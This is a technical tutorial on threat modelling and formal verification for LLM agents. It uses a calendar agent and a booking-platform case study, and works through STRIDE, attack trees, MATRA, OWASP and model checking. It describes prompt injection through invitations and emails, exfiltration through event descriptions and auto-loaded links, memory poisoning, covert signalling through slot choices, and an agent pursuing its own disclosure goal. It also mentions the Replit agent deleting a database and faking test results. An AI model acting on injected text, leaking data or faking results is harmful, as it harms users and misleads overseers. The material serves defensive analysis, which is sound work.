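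## Modelling threats from an adversary

A scenario reviewer looks for ways the calendar agent could disclose the appointment by accident. A threat modeller adds a person who wants the disclosure and is prepared to work for it. Unlikely combinations of circumstances then deserve more attention, because somebody may arrange them on purpose. The work usually goes in this order:

1. List the assets, which are the things worth protecting.
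2. List the adversaries and what each of them can do.
3. Draw the data flows and trust boundaries.
4. Look for threats at each element of the drawing, or at each crossing between elements.
5. Judge how likely each threat is and how much harm it would do.
6. Choose a response.

### Assets and adversaries

The calendar agent's assets are the private details in the calendar, the accuracy of the calendar, the user's name on outgoing email, and the agent's login credentials. In *MATRA*, a threat-modelling method for agents (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), the analyst asks the system's owners what they would lose if an adversary read each asset, altered it, or made it unavailable. For the calendar, the three answers are roughly L1 (disclosure), L3 (unwanted changes) and L4 (unresolved conflicts), so a team that has listed its losses has already done much of this step.

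It helps to describe adversaries by what they can reach, because motives are easy to invent and hard to check.

| Adversary | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who knows the user's address | Send invitations containing any text, as often as they like | Read the calendar |
| Colleague who shares a meeting | Edit that event and read what the agent writes in it | Read the user's other events |
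| Supplier of the calendar tool | Change the tool's description and its results | Log in to the user's mail |
| Thief with the calendar credential | Read and change the whole calendar | Send email as the user |

Van hamme and colleagues keep only adversaries who have a credible motive and a way into the system. This saves a lot of work, but each exclusion is an assumption and should be listed with the other assumptions. Any sensible list of adversaries includes the outsider, because the attack takes only one email.

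The outsider also changes the data-flow diagram, which has so far begun at the calendar:

outsider → calendar → context → language model → email text → mail service → recipient

Some calendar services display an invitation before the user has accepted it, so the outsider's words can reach the context without the user doing anything.

### The six STRIDE categories

Many teams use STRIDE, Microsoft's list of six kinds of threat, for the fourth step. Applying each category to an invitation with planted instructions identifies a different threat.

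| Category | What the adversary does | What the invitation could do |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Poses as someone else | The text reads as if the user had written it, and nothing in the context marks its author |
| Tampering | Alters data or code | The agent moves a meeting because the text asked it to |
| Repudiation | Denies an action that no record can pin on them | The log has an email from the user's account and no trace of the text that prompted it |
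| Information disclosure | Obtains data they may not see | The agent emails the week's events to the outsider |
| Denial of service | Makes the system unusable | Hundreds of overlapping invitations exhaust the agent's budget, and real conflicts stay unresolved |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers nobody gave them | Someone who may only propose a meeting gets to send mail in the user's name |

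Most of the other rows follow from the last one. If the agent gave a stranger's text only the stranger's authority, it would not move meetings or send email because that text told it to.

An analyst can apply the categories to each element or to each interaction. In the element version, the categories depend on the element's type. Outside parties usually get spoofing and repudiation, processes get all six, and data stores and arrows get tampering, disclosure and denial of service. The diagram above has two outside parties, two processes (the language model and the mail service), two stores (the calendar and the context) and five arrows, one of which carries the email text. That makes 4 + 12 + 6 + 15 = 37 questions. In the interaction version, the analyst considers all six categories for each arrow and the parties at its ends. Four of the five arrows cross a trust boundary, so a team that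 examines only those has 24 questions.

The interaction version suits agents better. Individually, the calendar stores its text correctly, the language model follows the text it receives, and the mail service delivers what it gets. The analyst finds the problem by looking at both ends of a data flow and seeing that a stranger's words reach a component that acts with the user's authority. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), an adaptation for AI systems, likewise has the analyst mark the boundaries on the data flows before listing the threats at each one.

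The element version's one advantage is that it makes the team look at parts that no suspicious arrow touches. Neither version shows how several crossings combine into one attack.

### An attack tree for the invitation

An attack tree puts the adversary's goal at the top and breaks it down into the steps that would achieve it. Some steps are alternatives, and others must all succeed. Here is a small tree for the calendar agent, with invented odds:

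- Goal: an outsider obtains private details of the user's week.
  - Route 1, through an invitation, requires both steps:
    - The language model acts on the text in the invitation (0.5).
    - An email containing the details leaves for the outsider's address (0.2).
  - Route 2, through the calendar account, requires both steps:
    - The outsider obtains the calendar credential (0.02).
    - The calendar service accepts it from an unfamiliar computer (0.5).

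The second number on each route is the chance of that step once the first has succeeded. Route 1 therefore works with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and route 2 with probability 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - (1 - 0.10)(1 - 0.01) = 0.109.$$

The team can use invented odds to compare mitigations, though not as a forecast. Closing route 2 would lower the total from 0.109 to 0.10, while halving the odds of the second step of route 1 would lower it to about 0.06. A team that started with stronger passwords because it knew how to implement them would be working on route 2, which offers the smaller reduction.

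The tree also omits a route in which the agent uses `update_event` to write the details into the description of the event in the invitation. The outsider organised that event and can normally read its description. Van hamme and colleagues concede that a tree is only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues consulted, but they point out that its structure at least shows which branches a newly discovered technique affects.

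### One attempt and twenty

The figure of 0.10 for route 1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. An outsider can send more than one invitation. With success rate $p$ per attempt and $n$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^n,$$

which for $p = 0.10$ and $n = 20$ is 0.88. A safeguard that stops nine attempts in ten will probably fail against anyone who tries twenty times. Cutting the rate per attempt to 0.01 still leaves a chance of 0.18. To keep the chance over twenty attempts below 5%, the rate per attempt has to be under about 0.0026, or one in 390.

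Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose a certain text always works against one in ten versions of a language model and never works against the other nine. The average success rate is again 0.10, but trying the text twenty times against the same version has the same 0.10 chance of success as trying it once. An adversary who rewords the text each time and learns from the results will succeed more often than this, and possibly more often than the formula for independent attempts predicts.

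The calendar agent also lets an outsider repeat an attack without further effort, because an invitation in the calendar enters the context each time the agent checks for conflicts. If the user edits the calendar twenty times in a month, the outsider gets twenty attempts from one invitation. The invitation's wording stays the same, but the rest of the context changes, so the language model may respond to it differently each time. A likelihood rating for this threat therefore needs to include the number of attempts and the period they cover.

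### Choosing a response

The team can remove the feature that makes the threat possible, reduce the likelihood or the harm, pass the risk to someone else (such as an insurer), or accept the risk and document that decision.

To remove the feature, the harness could keep descriptions written by strangers out of the context. The agent can still resolve most conflicts from titles and times, but a title is also text, and a determined outsider will use it. To reduce the harm, the harness could send email only to attendees of the event concerned, but the outsider is an attendee of their own event. The fixed template from the scenario review works better because it reveals nothing to a stranger about any event but their own. The same restriction has to cover the text that `update_event` writes, or the route missing from the tree stays open.

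### What agents change

In an agent, data can act as instructions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four open-source personal agents, including the popular OpenClaw, and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. Security instructions in that context are not a reliable defence, because only the language model applies them and later text can override them.

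The language model also fills several roles at once. In the calendar agent, it reads the invitation, decides what to do about it, and writes the outgoing email, all with the user's permissions. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat catalogue from a non-profit that publishes security guidance, connects this to an old problem called the confused deputy. A confused deputy is a program that uses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The mail service accepts the agent's request because it is valid and comes from an authorised account.

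Memory lets an attack outlast the session in which it arrived. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule to a travel agent until its memory records chartered flights as free. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes an experiment called MINJA in which attackers who could only send ordinary queries planted entries in an agent's memory with 98.2% success. That figure measures only the first step of an attack, not whether the agent then acts on the entries. The calendar agent has no memory component, but the calendar acts as one, because whatever the agent writes into an event comes back the next time it lists events.

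Tools that are harmless on their own can do harm in combination. `list_events` discloses nothing to outsiders and `send_email` has no private details of its own, so checking either call alone would find nothing wrong. OWASP gives an example similar to the calendar agent, in which an attacker gets an office assistant to search its user's data and send what it finds in a calendar invitation addressed to the attacker. A team that had classed the calendar as an internal tool would not have guarded against this leak.

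Testing is a weak substitute for analysis, at least for attacks that build up over several sessions. Chu surveyed 116 papers and found no benchmark that covers such attacks. One person classified all the papers, and the search left out most industry reports, so such a benchmark may exist outside the published research.

### Layers and lists

Several groups have written threat-modelling prompts specifically for agents. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduces MAESTRO, a framework for dividing an agent and its surroundings into seven layers and looking for threats in each. The questions in the last column apply these layers to the calendar agent.

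| Layer | Contents | Question for the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | Could someone tamper with the model before the supplier delivers it? |
| 2. Data operations | Stored data that the agent uses | How long does a stranger's text stay in the calendar? |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Software for building agents | Could a malicious update reach a library in the harness? |
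| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and cloud accounts | Who else can read the credentials on the server? |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | Do the logs hold copies of private event details? |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across the other layers | Could an adversary evade an AI system that screens outgoing email? |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, applications, other agents, marketplaces | Could a fake calendar tool pose as the real one? |

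Most of these questions concern things the calendar diagram leaves out, such as the server, the logs, the libraries and the model's supplier. MAESTRO is useful for checking the scope of a diagram but less useful for deciding which threats matter, since Huang lists 38 for layers 3 to 7 alone and a small team will struggle to take them all seriously. The invitation also belongs in at least three layers, as stored data in layer 2, unchecked input in layer 3 and a manipulated goal in layer 7.

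OWASP's catalogue has 17 numbered threats, from memory poisoning (T1) to supply chain compromise (T17), and six questions that help an analyst pick the relevant ones:

- Does the agent work out its own steps?
- Does it rely on stored memory?
- Does it act through tools?
- Does it rely on authentication?
- Does it need people in order to function?
- Does it depend on other agents?

For the calendar agent, the last answer is no, which removes threats such as poisoned messages between agents. The second answer is also no according to the design documents, so a hasty team would skip memory poisoning and overlook that the calendar itself acts as a store.

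OWASP deliberately follows no particular methodology in the catalogue and recommends that practitioners choose one that suits their organisation. The MAESTRO playbook's *Overview* likewise presents the layers as a complement to OWASP's list.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces a shorter OWASP list for a wider audience and gives an incident for most entries. The first entry is goal hijacking, and its example is EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts were used to steal data through an office assistant.

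The two lists classify some of the same incidents differently, although OWASP released them together and describes them as synchronised. The top ten classifies the destructive prompt that an attacker slipped into Amazon's Q coding assistant as tool misuse, while the catalogue classifies it as a supply chain attack. Both labels are defensible, because the attacker used the supply chain to bring about the misuse. The Replit incident, in which a coding agent deleted a real database and produced false test results, is listed under rogue agents in one and supply chain attacks in the other. The categories are useful as prompts for finding threats, but a count of threats per category means very little.

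### MATRA and the booking platform

MATRA works back from possible damage to the threats that could cause it. Analysts draw the system, agree with its owners which impacts matter, build an attack tree under each impact, and then rate the risk. They use catalogues such as OWASP's only to fill in the branches, so they spend no time on threats that lead to no serious impact.

To rate a route, the analyst compares the adversary's skill with the skill the route requires, and judges how likely the route is to succeed against the existing controls. Each objective in the tree gets the rating of its easiest route. The scenario gets the rating of its hardest objective, because the adversary must achieve every objective. The analyst then combines likelihood and impact, each rated low, moderate or high, into a risk score from 1 to 9.

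Unlike the calendar tree's arithmetic, this rule takes the lowest rating for steps that must all succeed, although multiplying their probabilities would give a lower result. For alternatives, it takes the highest rating, so the number of alternatives has no effect. Ten independent routes at 0.10 each give an adversary a 65% chance, but the rule would rate them the same as a single route. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and recommend also looking at the full set of feasible routes. They don't specify how many attempts the ratings cover.

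Their case study concerns a solo developer who runs an online booking platform for businesses and uses OpenClaw on a personal workstation. The developer instructs the agent through the chat service Telegram, and the agent also reads and answers customers' support email. It can run commands, edit files, browse the web, send messages and keep long-term memories, and it can query the production database that holds every customer, booking and invoice. The database password is stored in a file in the agent's workspace. OpenClaw offers a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running commands and handling files, but it is off by default. The message tool and the browser run outside the sandbox even when it is on.

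From seven assets, the case study derives nine impacts:

- An adversary obtains the agent's access keys.
- The agent sends unauthorised messages to customers or contacts.
- Source code or secrets leak.
- Someone poisons the agent's long-term memory.
- Heavy database queries disrupt bookings and payments.
- Customer records leave the company.
- A configuration change weakens the security controls.
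- Booking or invoice records become corrupted.
- Customers receive fraudulent messages from the agent that ask for their passwords.

Every impact is high except that of the poisoned memory, which is moderate. Van hamme and colleagues consider four sources of threat (a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accident) and calculate scores for three of the impacts.

| Impact and source | Controls | Likelihood | Risk |
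|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records leave, malicious customer | Default | High | 9 |
| | Sandbox without network access | High | 9 |
| | Sandbox, limits on email recipients, cleaning of links in replies | Low | 3 |
| Platform disrupted, competitor | Default | High | 9 |
| | Limits on database queries | Low | 3 |
| Records corrupted, accident | Default | Moderate | 6 |
| | Read-only database access | Low | 3 |

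In the second row, a malicious customer hides instructions in a support email, and the agent looks up other customers' records and sends them out. Cutting the sandbox off from the network blocks one exit, but the agent can still email the records from outside the sandbox or put them in a web address that the developer's chat program loads automatically. The risk score therefore does not fall until controls cover those exits too. The likelihood that the agent obeys the hidden instructions stays high throughout, because its job is to read customers' email. Van hamme and colleagues think input filters help but cannot eliminate prompt injection, so they focus mostly on limiting what the agent can do if it obeys.

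In the accident, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent leaves out the "unpaid" condition and cancels paid bookings too. Customers get false notices, and the payment system starts issuing refunds. Read-only access would prevent this, but it would also block the cancellations the developer asked for. The other control, human confirmation before the database commits a change, lets the agent do the task but depends on someone reading the query carefully.

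The scores are expert judgements. Nobody attacked the booking platform, so the drop from 9 to 3 doesn't mean that two thirds of the danger has gone. Some of the ratings also depend on how MATRA combines its inputs. The case study rates the impact of accidental database corruption as moderate, but MATRA gives each scenario the highest rating from any source, which here is the adversarial one. With the moderate rating, the accident would score 4 by default and 2 with read-only access. The ranking of the controls, which is more useful than the scores, would stay the same.

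The case study also assumes that the controls work as configured. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) sorted 470 security advisories about OpenClaw and found recurring flaws in the component that decides which commands may run, including failures to parse a command correctly. An allow-list with such a flaw deserves a worse rating than the design suggests.

### Whether STRIDE fails for agents

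Huang argues that STRIDE doesn't address attacks on machine learning, such as poisoned training data, and that it handles autonomous behaviour and interactions between agents poorly. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) goes further and calls STRIDE inadequate because it treats the architecture as static. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), however, applies STRIDE's six categories to systems built on language models without adding a seventh.

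Much of the disagreement comes from how analysts draw the system. An analyst who draws the calendar agent as one box labelled "agent", with arrows to the calendar and the mail service, sees a trusted program using its own tools and will find little with the STRIDE categories beyond stolen passwords and lost messages. Pirch and colleagues' comparison with operating systems suggests a better drawing. They treat the language model as an untrusted user, the harness as the kernel that should check every request, the context as memory, and the tools as the calls a user makes to the kernel. This drawing shows that an outsider can write to the memory of a user who can send email. An analyst who knows STRIDE will record this as tampering and elevation of privilege without any special knowledge of AI.

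The same remedy works for several of Huang's gaps. Poisoned training data counts as tampering once the diagram includes the model's supplier and its data, and *STRIDE-AI* extends the category in this way. A second agent appears as another box with its own arrows. Slow attacks through memory appear as a loop in which the agent writes to a store and later reads from it, although the diagram doesn't show that weeks may pass in between.

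Some of Huang's criticism of STRIDE is right. Its six general categories won't suggest prompt injection to an analyst who has never heard of it, but OWASP's list will. STRIDE also has no category for an agent that pursues the wrong goal unprompted. However, Huang compared what the frameworks cover and didn't test how analysts fared with each on the same agent. Experiments have measured STRIDE's precision on conventional software, but they don't settle how well it works on agents. "Fails" is too strong on this evidence, and Huang also accepts STRIDE as a starting point. A team that already knows STRIDE can keep using it if they draw the language model as an untrusted party and read OWASP's list first.

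### Harm without an attacker

The main limit of looking for adversaries is that it can miss harms nobody would cause on purpose, as the email to Bob shows. An analyst who applies STRIDE to the crossings may well write "information disclosure" on the arrow to Bob. But no one, including Bob and the user, has a motive to cause the disclosure, so a team that keeps only credible adversaries will delete the entry. Missed notices (L2) are even easier to overlook, because an adversary gains little from Bob turning up at the wrong time.

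MATRA partly addresses this by including accident among its sources of threat. Van hamme and colleagues recommend always keeping accident on the list when an agent acts without confirmation. But it is a single entry, and it doesn't lead the analyst through late, missing and excessive commands as STPA does. For the calendar agent, it would prompt the analyst to consider mistakes without suggesting which ones.

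Threats that come from an agent's own aims are even harder to cover with a method built around adversaries. OWASP has an entry for them, misaligned and deceptive behaviours (T7), which its main table describes as arising without direct malicious input. But elsewhere in the catalogue, the description of T7 begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection, and in the T7 example for an office assistant, an attacker gives the instructions. The analysis returns to outside attackers even in the one entry meant for threats from the agent itself.

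The direct solution is to add the agent to the table of adversaries as an insider. In the attack tree, an outsider on route 1 must first get the language model to act on planted text and then get an email out. An agent whose own goal is to disclose the details skips the first step, so its chance of success, given that goal, is 0.20 rather than the outsider's 0.10. Filters on incoming text don't stop such an agent. Limits on recipients and wording still work as before, provided they don't depend on the language model to comply. Nobody can defend an estimate of how likely an agent is to have this goal, so the entry is better used to test the controls than ranked as a risk.

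The calendar agent can read the whole calendar, call its three tools in any order until its budget runs out, and choose the words of every email and event description. It can't change the harness or obtain new permissions unless someone has given it a tool that does either.

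## Proving properties of the agent's control layer

The calendar agent can call its three tools in any order, and a reviewer who imagines accidents or attackers examines only some of those orders. Formal verification can examine all of them, but only within a formal model of the agent and only for properties someone has written down. The most automated form is model checking, in which software visits every state the formal model can reach.

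### The language model as a chooser

In some autonomous systems, engineers can verify the part that makes the decisions. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) describes how Webster and colleagues checked the program controlling a pilotless aircraft against the UK's Rules of the Air. They could do this because the programmers had written the program's decisions as explicit beliefs, goals and rules, whereas a language model has no such rules to check.

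The analyst therefore leaves the language model's judgement out of the formal model and assumes that the language model may request any available call, with any content, at any step. This matches Dehghantanha's advice to assume the worst of the language model.

This chooser behaves far worse than a real language model normally would, so the checker may report a run that will never happen in practice. But if the chooser doesn't disclose private details to Bob in any run, neither will the real agent, as long as the formal model is accurate.

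The proof covers only the control layer, meaning the harness, the tools' permissions and any guard. It can establish that the agent cannot move a meeting without the user's confirmation, but not that 3 pm is a sensible time to suggest.

### How a model checker searches

The transition system for the calendar agent has three yes-or-no facts: whether private details are in the context ($r$), whether Bob is waiting to hear about a change ($p$), and whether Bob has received private details ($d$). The property is that $d$ stays 0. A model checker works like this:

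1. Put the starting state, $(0,0,0)$, on a list of states to visit.
2. Take the next state off the list and check the property there.
3. If the property fails, stop and print the steps that led to this state. They are the counterexample.
4. Otherwise, find every state that one permitted step can reach, and add the new ones to the end of the list.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty. The property then holds in every reachable state.

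The checker finds $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ one step from the start, then $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$ after another step. The state $(1,0,1)$ has $d = 1$, so the checker stops and prints `list_events`, `send_email`. Because it works outward one step at a time, it finds the shortest counterexample and stops before reaching the longer run in the story (`list_events`, `update_event`, `send_email`). The team has to run the checker again after each repair.

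Suppose the harness refuses every email that contains private details. This removes the step that sets $d$ to 1, and the search now finds four states, all with $d = 0$, before the list runs out. The agent can still produce infinitely many runs by listing the events repeatedly, but they all stay within these four states. Testers of the same agent faced about 10 trillion runs of five calls. The checker avoids searching that many runs partly because it visits each state only once, but mostly because the formal model ignores which event moved and the email's exact wording.

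The formal model still lacks the route through event descriptions. Once the analyst adds it, `list_events` followed by `update_event` becomes a new counterexample, even though the harness still guards every email. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) identifies matching the formal model to the assumptions engineers made at earlier stages as the most significant barrier to certifying such systems.

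### Always, next and eventually

Some requirements concern the order in which things happen, and analysts write these in temporal logic. Three operators cover most of what the calendar agent needs:

- $\mathbf{AG}\,x$ ("always") means that $x$ is true in every state of every run.
- $\mathbf{AX}\,x$ ("next") means that $x$ is true in every state that can come next.
- $\mathbf{AF}\,x$ ("eventually") means that on every run, $x$ becomes true sooner or later.

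The privacy property is $\mathbf{AG}\,\neg d$, where $\neg$ means "not". The duty to notify Bob is $\mathbf{AG}(p \to \mathbf{AF}\,\neg p)$, where $\to$ means "implies". This second formula means that whenever Bob is waiting, he is eventually notified.

Privacy is a safety property because it requires that something bad never happens. Notification requires that something good eventually happens, which makes it a liveness property. "Safety" is narrower here than in everyday use, since a missed notification can also cause harm.

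A finite run can be a counterexample to a safety property, because Bob can't unlearn what he has read. For a liveness property, the checker looks for a loop in which Bob never hears, because after any finite run he might still hear at the next step. One obvious loop is for the calendar agent to call `update_event` once and then `list_events` forever. A real agent would eventually exhaust its budget, but Bob still wouldn't hear.

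### Labels that travel with the data

Evaluating $d$ requires a way to tell whether an email contains private details. Information-flow control provides one by labelling each piece of data with who may see it. Doshi and colleagues use it in their privacy specification for the calendar agent. Non-attendees may not see event details, anything derived from those details is at least as private, and no email may contain data that its recipient may not see. The user can explicitly change a label.

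If each label is a set of permitted readers, text that draws on two sources gets only the readers they share. The clinic appointment has the label {user} and Bob's meeting has the label {user, Bob}, so text derived from both gets

$$\{\text{user}\} \cap \{\text{user}, \text{Bob}\} = \{\text{user}\}.$$

Bob isn't in this set, so the harness won't send him the text. Nobody has to recognise that "STD treatment" is sensitive, because the label comes from the list of attendees.

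This rule is crude, though, because once `list_events` has put the whole calendar into the context, everything the language model writes counts as derived from the appointment, including "moved to 3 pm". The fixed template largely avoids this, because the harness copies the title and times directly from Bob's own event. Strictly, even the new time is private, since the agent chose 3 pm because of the appointment. The user's "yes" to 3 pm therefore has to count as permission to share the time and nothing else, or Bob could never learn when his meeting is. A language model could still encode private information in its choice of slot. With ten slots available, each move could carry up to $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits.

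Doshi and colleagues would also require every tool to have labels for what it can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. The harness could then keep private data away from any tool that writes to outsiders, and ask the user when a label is "unsure".

A wrong label can cause a leak without making the proof incorrect. Suppose the user accidentally adds the office mailing list to the clinic appointment. Every colleague on the list then counts as a permitted reader, and the harness may send them the details without violating the specification. The proof shows only that data goes where its labels allow, so somebody has to check the labels separately.

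### "Directly followed", with two attendees

Doshi and colleagues' other specification says that each `update_event` must be "directly followed" by one `send_email` to every attendee. If Bob is the only attendee, this is $\mathbf{AG}(u \to \mathbf{AX}\,\neg p)$, where $u$ is a new fact: the latest call was `update_event`. Now suppose that Dana attends the meeting too, and replace $p$ with $w_B$ and $w_D$, which record whether Bob and Dana are still waiting. The rule becomes

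$$\mathbf{AG}\big(u \to \mathbf{AX}(\neg w_B \wedge \neg w_D)\big).$$

The agent makes one call per step, and `send_email` takes one address. After the agent moves the meeting, both attendees are waiting to be notified, but the next call can notify only one of them. Moving the meeting therefore breaks the rule, whatever the agent does afterwards.

A useless agent can also satisfy the rule. If the harness refused every `update_event`, $u$ would never be 1 and the checker would report that the rule holds. Logicians call such a result vacuous. To detect this, analysts also have the checker search for a run in which something useful happens. They write this as $\mathbf{EF}\,x$, which means that at least one run reaches a state where $x$ is true.

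Elsewhere in the paper, Doshi and colleagues state the rule more loosely, as one email per attendee after each update, which a team could make precise in several ways.

| Repaired rule | What it permits | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One call emails all the attendees | The original wording, taken literally | Everyone gets the same text, so it can contain only what all of them may see |
| The next calls are the emails, one per attendee | Emails in any order | No other call may come in between, not even a second attempt at a rejected email |
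| No further update until everyone has heard | Other calls in between | The agent may stop without emailing anyone |
| Everyone eventually hears | Any order, including two updates before one email | The email may arrive after the meeting |

A sensible combination is to forbid further updates until everyone has heard, and to set a deadline for the emails. The deadline also makes the duty to send them a safety property, because a finite run can violate it. Luckcuck mentions UPPAAL as a model checker that can handle time. The engineer who writes the formula shouldn't choose the rule alone, because it determines how late Dana may hear about her meeting.

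### When a refusal leaves Bob uninformed

A design can satisfy the privacy property and still fail to notify anyone. Suppose the harness refuses private text, and the agent repeats the run from the story:

1. The agent calls `list_events`, which succeeds.
2. It calls `update_event` to move the meeting. Bob and Dana are now waiting.
3. It calls `send_email` with the clinic in the text, and the harness refuses.

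At this point $d$ is still 0, but $w_B$ and $w_D$ are still 1. The chooser may submit the same text forever or give up. No one has received any private details, and Bob arrives at noon.

A stricter guard can't fix this, because it can block a call but can't make the language model generate a better one. Doshi and colleagues' most conservative option, which forbids `send_email` after `list_events`, makes the problem worse. The agent normally has to list the events before it can resolve a conflict, so it can't email the attendees about any meeting it then moves.

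The solution is for the harness, instead of the language model, to send the template after every successful update. Both properties then hold whatever the language model requests, assuming the harness keeps running and the mail service accepts the messages. The properties should be checked together, because a team that checked only privacy would have approved the version that never tells Bob.

### From 32 states to eight million

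The formal model now has $r$, $d$, $u$ and one waiting fact per attendee, with $d$ covering a disclosure to any of them. Each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states, so two attendees and twenty attendees give

$$2^{3+2} = 32 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2^{3+20} = 8{,}388{,}608.$$

Without a guard, the agent can reach only 14 of these 32 states. But the growth in the number of states is still a problem. At a million states per second (an invented speed), a checker would need about eight seconds to go through all the states for twenty attendees, and more than three months for forty. Luckcuck names this growth, known as state-space explosion, as one of the two obvious drawbacks of model checking, along with the work of writing the formal model.

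Analysts usually respond by making the formal model coarser. If the harness treats all attendees alike, a count of those still waiting can replace the twenty separate facts, and the model needs only $8 \times 21 = 168$ states. The count still shows whether anyone is waiting, though not who. Luckcuck describes a similar simplification for robot software whose components send each other messages. That formal model contained only the sending rates and buffer sizes, which was enough to check that no buffer would overflow.

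### Choosing a technique

Exhaustive model checking is one of several options.

| Technique | What it can establish | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded search | No run up to a fixed length breaks the property | A longer run might |
| Full model checking | No run of the formal model breaks the property | The states must be few enough to search |
| Probabilistic checking | How likely a violation is, or an upper limit on that | Somebody has to supply the error rates |
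| Theorem proving | The property holds for systems of any size | Experts often have to guide the proof |

Bounded search, which examines every run of a model up to a limit, suits a design that is still changing. Doshi and colleagues applied it to the calendar agent, describing the agent's tools, messages and labels in Alloy, a language for formal models. Without any rules, the search quickly found a run in which private data leaked in an email. With the rules in place, it found no leak but still found useful runs, such as creating an event, rescheduling it and emailing the participants. They conclude that violations "cannot occur", but their search supports this only up to its limit, which they don't report.

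For a small formal model, a bounded search can be as good as a full one. In the transition system with Bob as the only attendee, every reachable state is within three steps of the start, so a three-step search settles the privacy property.

Theorem proving can cover any number of attendees. For the harness that refuses private text, the proof is short. $d$ starts at 0 and no permitted step changes it from 0 to 1, so $d$ stays 0 however many steps or attendees there are. Realistic proofs are much longer. Luckcuck cites a proof that a ground rover avoids collisions, in which the software completed 85% of the steps automatically, and warns that theorem proving can be harder to learn and its results harder to explain.

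*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where one group looked for a more systematic way to choose verification techniques. The group scored the workshop's case studies, most of them robots, from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics, including how open the environment is, how much it changes, how risky a failure would be and how quickly a person would have to take over. Farrell and colleagues suggest scoring each verification technique on how well it handles the same characteristics, then comparing its scores with the system's. They stress that the scores are subjective, and they don't score the techniques themselves, so for now the list is mainly useful as a set of questions.

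The calendar agent's environment is open, because strangers can send invitations, and its tools may change often. For both reasons, an automatic check that the team can rerun after every change suits it better than a proof that needs an expert's attention each time.

A team can also use different techniques for different components. Farrell and colleagues recommend writing down what each component assumes and what it guarantees. The harness, for example, assumes that the calendar service supplies the right attendees, and guarantees that emails contain only what those attendees may see. Model checking suits the harness, while the team might have to test the calendar service. Farrell and colleagues consider it an open question how to combine the results into one level of confidence, or even how to be sure that different techniques have verified the same property.

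### When some of the facts are probabilities

With the template, the calendar agent doesn't have to judge free text. But an agent that sends documents may have to rely on a redaction tool that sometimes fails. For such cases, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper limit on the probability of a leak in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*.

In their example, an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B and sends it to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B is sensitive with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. The agent leaks something if file A is sensitive and the redaction fails, or if file B is sensitive. If these facts are independent, the probability of a leak is

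$$0.09 + 0.2 - (0.09 \times 0.2) = 0.272,$$

where $0.09 = 0.9 \times 0.1$ is the chance that sensitive data from file A gets through.

But they may not be independent, because the redaction tool might fail on exactly the type of data that file A contains. In the worst case, every failure of the tool coincides with a sensitive file A (0.1), and file B is sensitive only on other occasions (0.2), which gives 0.30. If company policy is to block anything with a risk of 30% or more, the calculation that assumes independence would allow the files through.

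The exact worst case takes too long to calculate for large problems, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster approximation and prove that it never falls below the exact value. Their theorem is about this calculation, not about any particular agent. It assumes that the error rates and the description of how each command passes on sensitive data are correct. It also assumes that an attacker can't make the tools fail more often, which is hard to accept when the attacker writes the text that a classifier reads.

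They tested the method on 197 sequences of shell commands, 377 recorded agent runs and six analyses of cryptographic software. For the commands and agent runs, they generated the error rates at random. The method blocked every action whose worst-case risk exceeded the chosen limit, as the theorem guarantees. The more informative result is that at least 98% of its blocks were correct in every test. A simulation that assumed independence missed up to 40% of the actions that should have been blocked.

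These tests provide little evidence about long runs. Solko-Breslin and colleagues left out commands and agent runs with more than 12 facts and rules, because they couldn't calculate the exact answer for comparison. They also acknowledge that the upper limit can climb to 100% as a run gets longer. For example, if each email has a 1% chance of leaking something, the upper limit is 20% after twenty emails and 100% after a hundred. If leaks were independent, the chance of at least one in a hundred emails would be 63%. A guard that uses the upper limit could therefore block a busy agent completely.

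### Thirty properties for agents that delegate

Some agents divide a request into subtasks and hand them to other agents and tools. Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, write 30 properties in temporal logic for such a design. Sixteen cover the host agent, which deals with the user and delegates the work, and 14 cover the life of a subtask. For example:

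- Every request eventually gets a response: $\mathbf{AG}(\text{request} \to \mathbf{AF}\,\text{response})$.
- The host agent calls an outside agent or tool only if it has passed validation: $\mathbf{AG}(\text{call} \to \text{validated})$.
- A subtask that ends in a permanent error stays there: $\mathbf{AG}(\text{error} \to \mathbf{AX}\,\text{error})$.

Allegrini and colleagues specify these properties but don't report running a model checker, so they haven't proved them for any working system. They also assume that the module that validates outside agents and tools works correctly, so a malicious tool that passes validation would satisfy the property.

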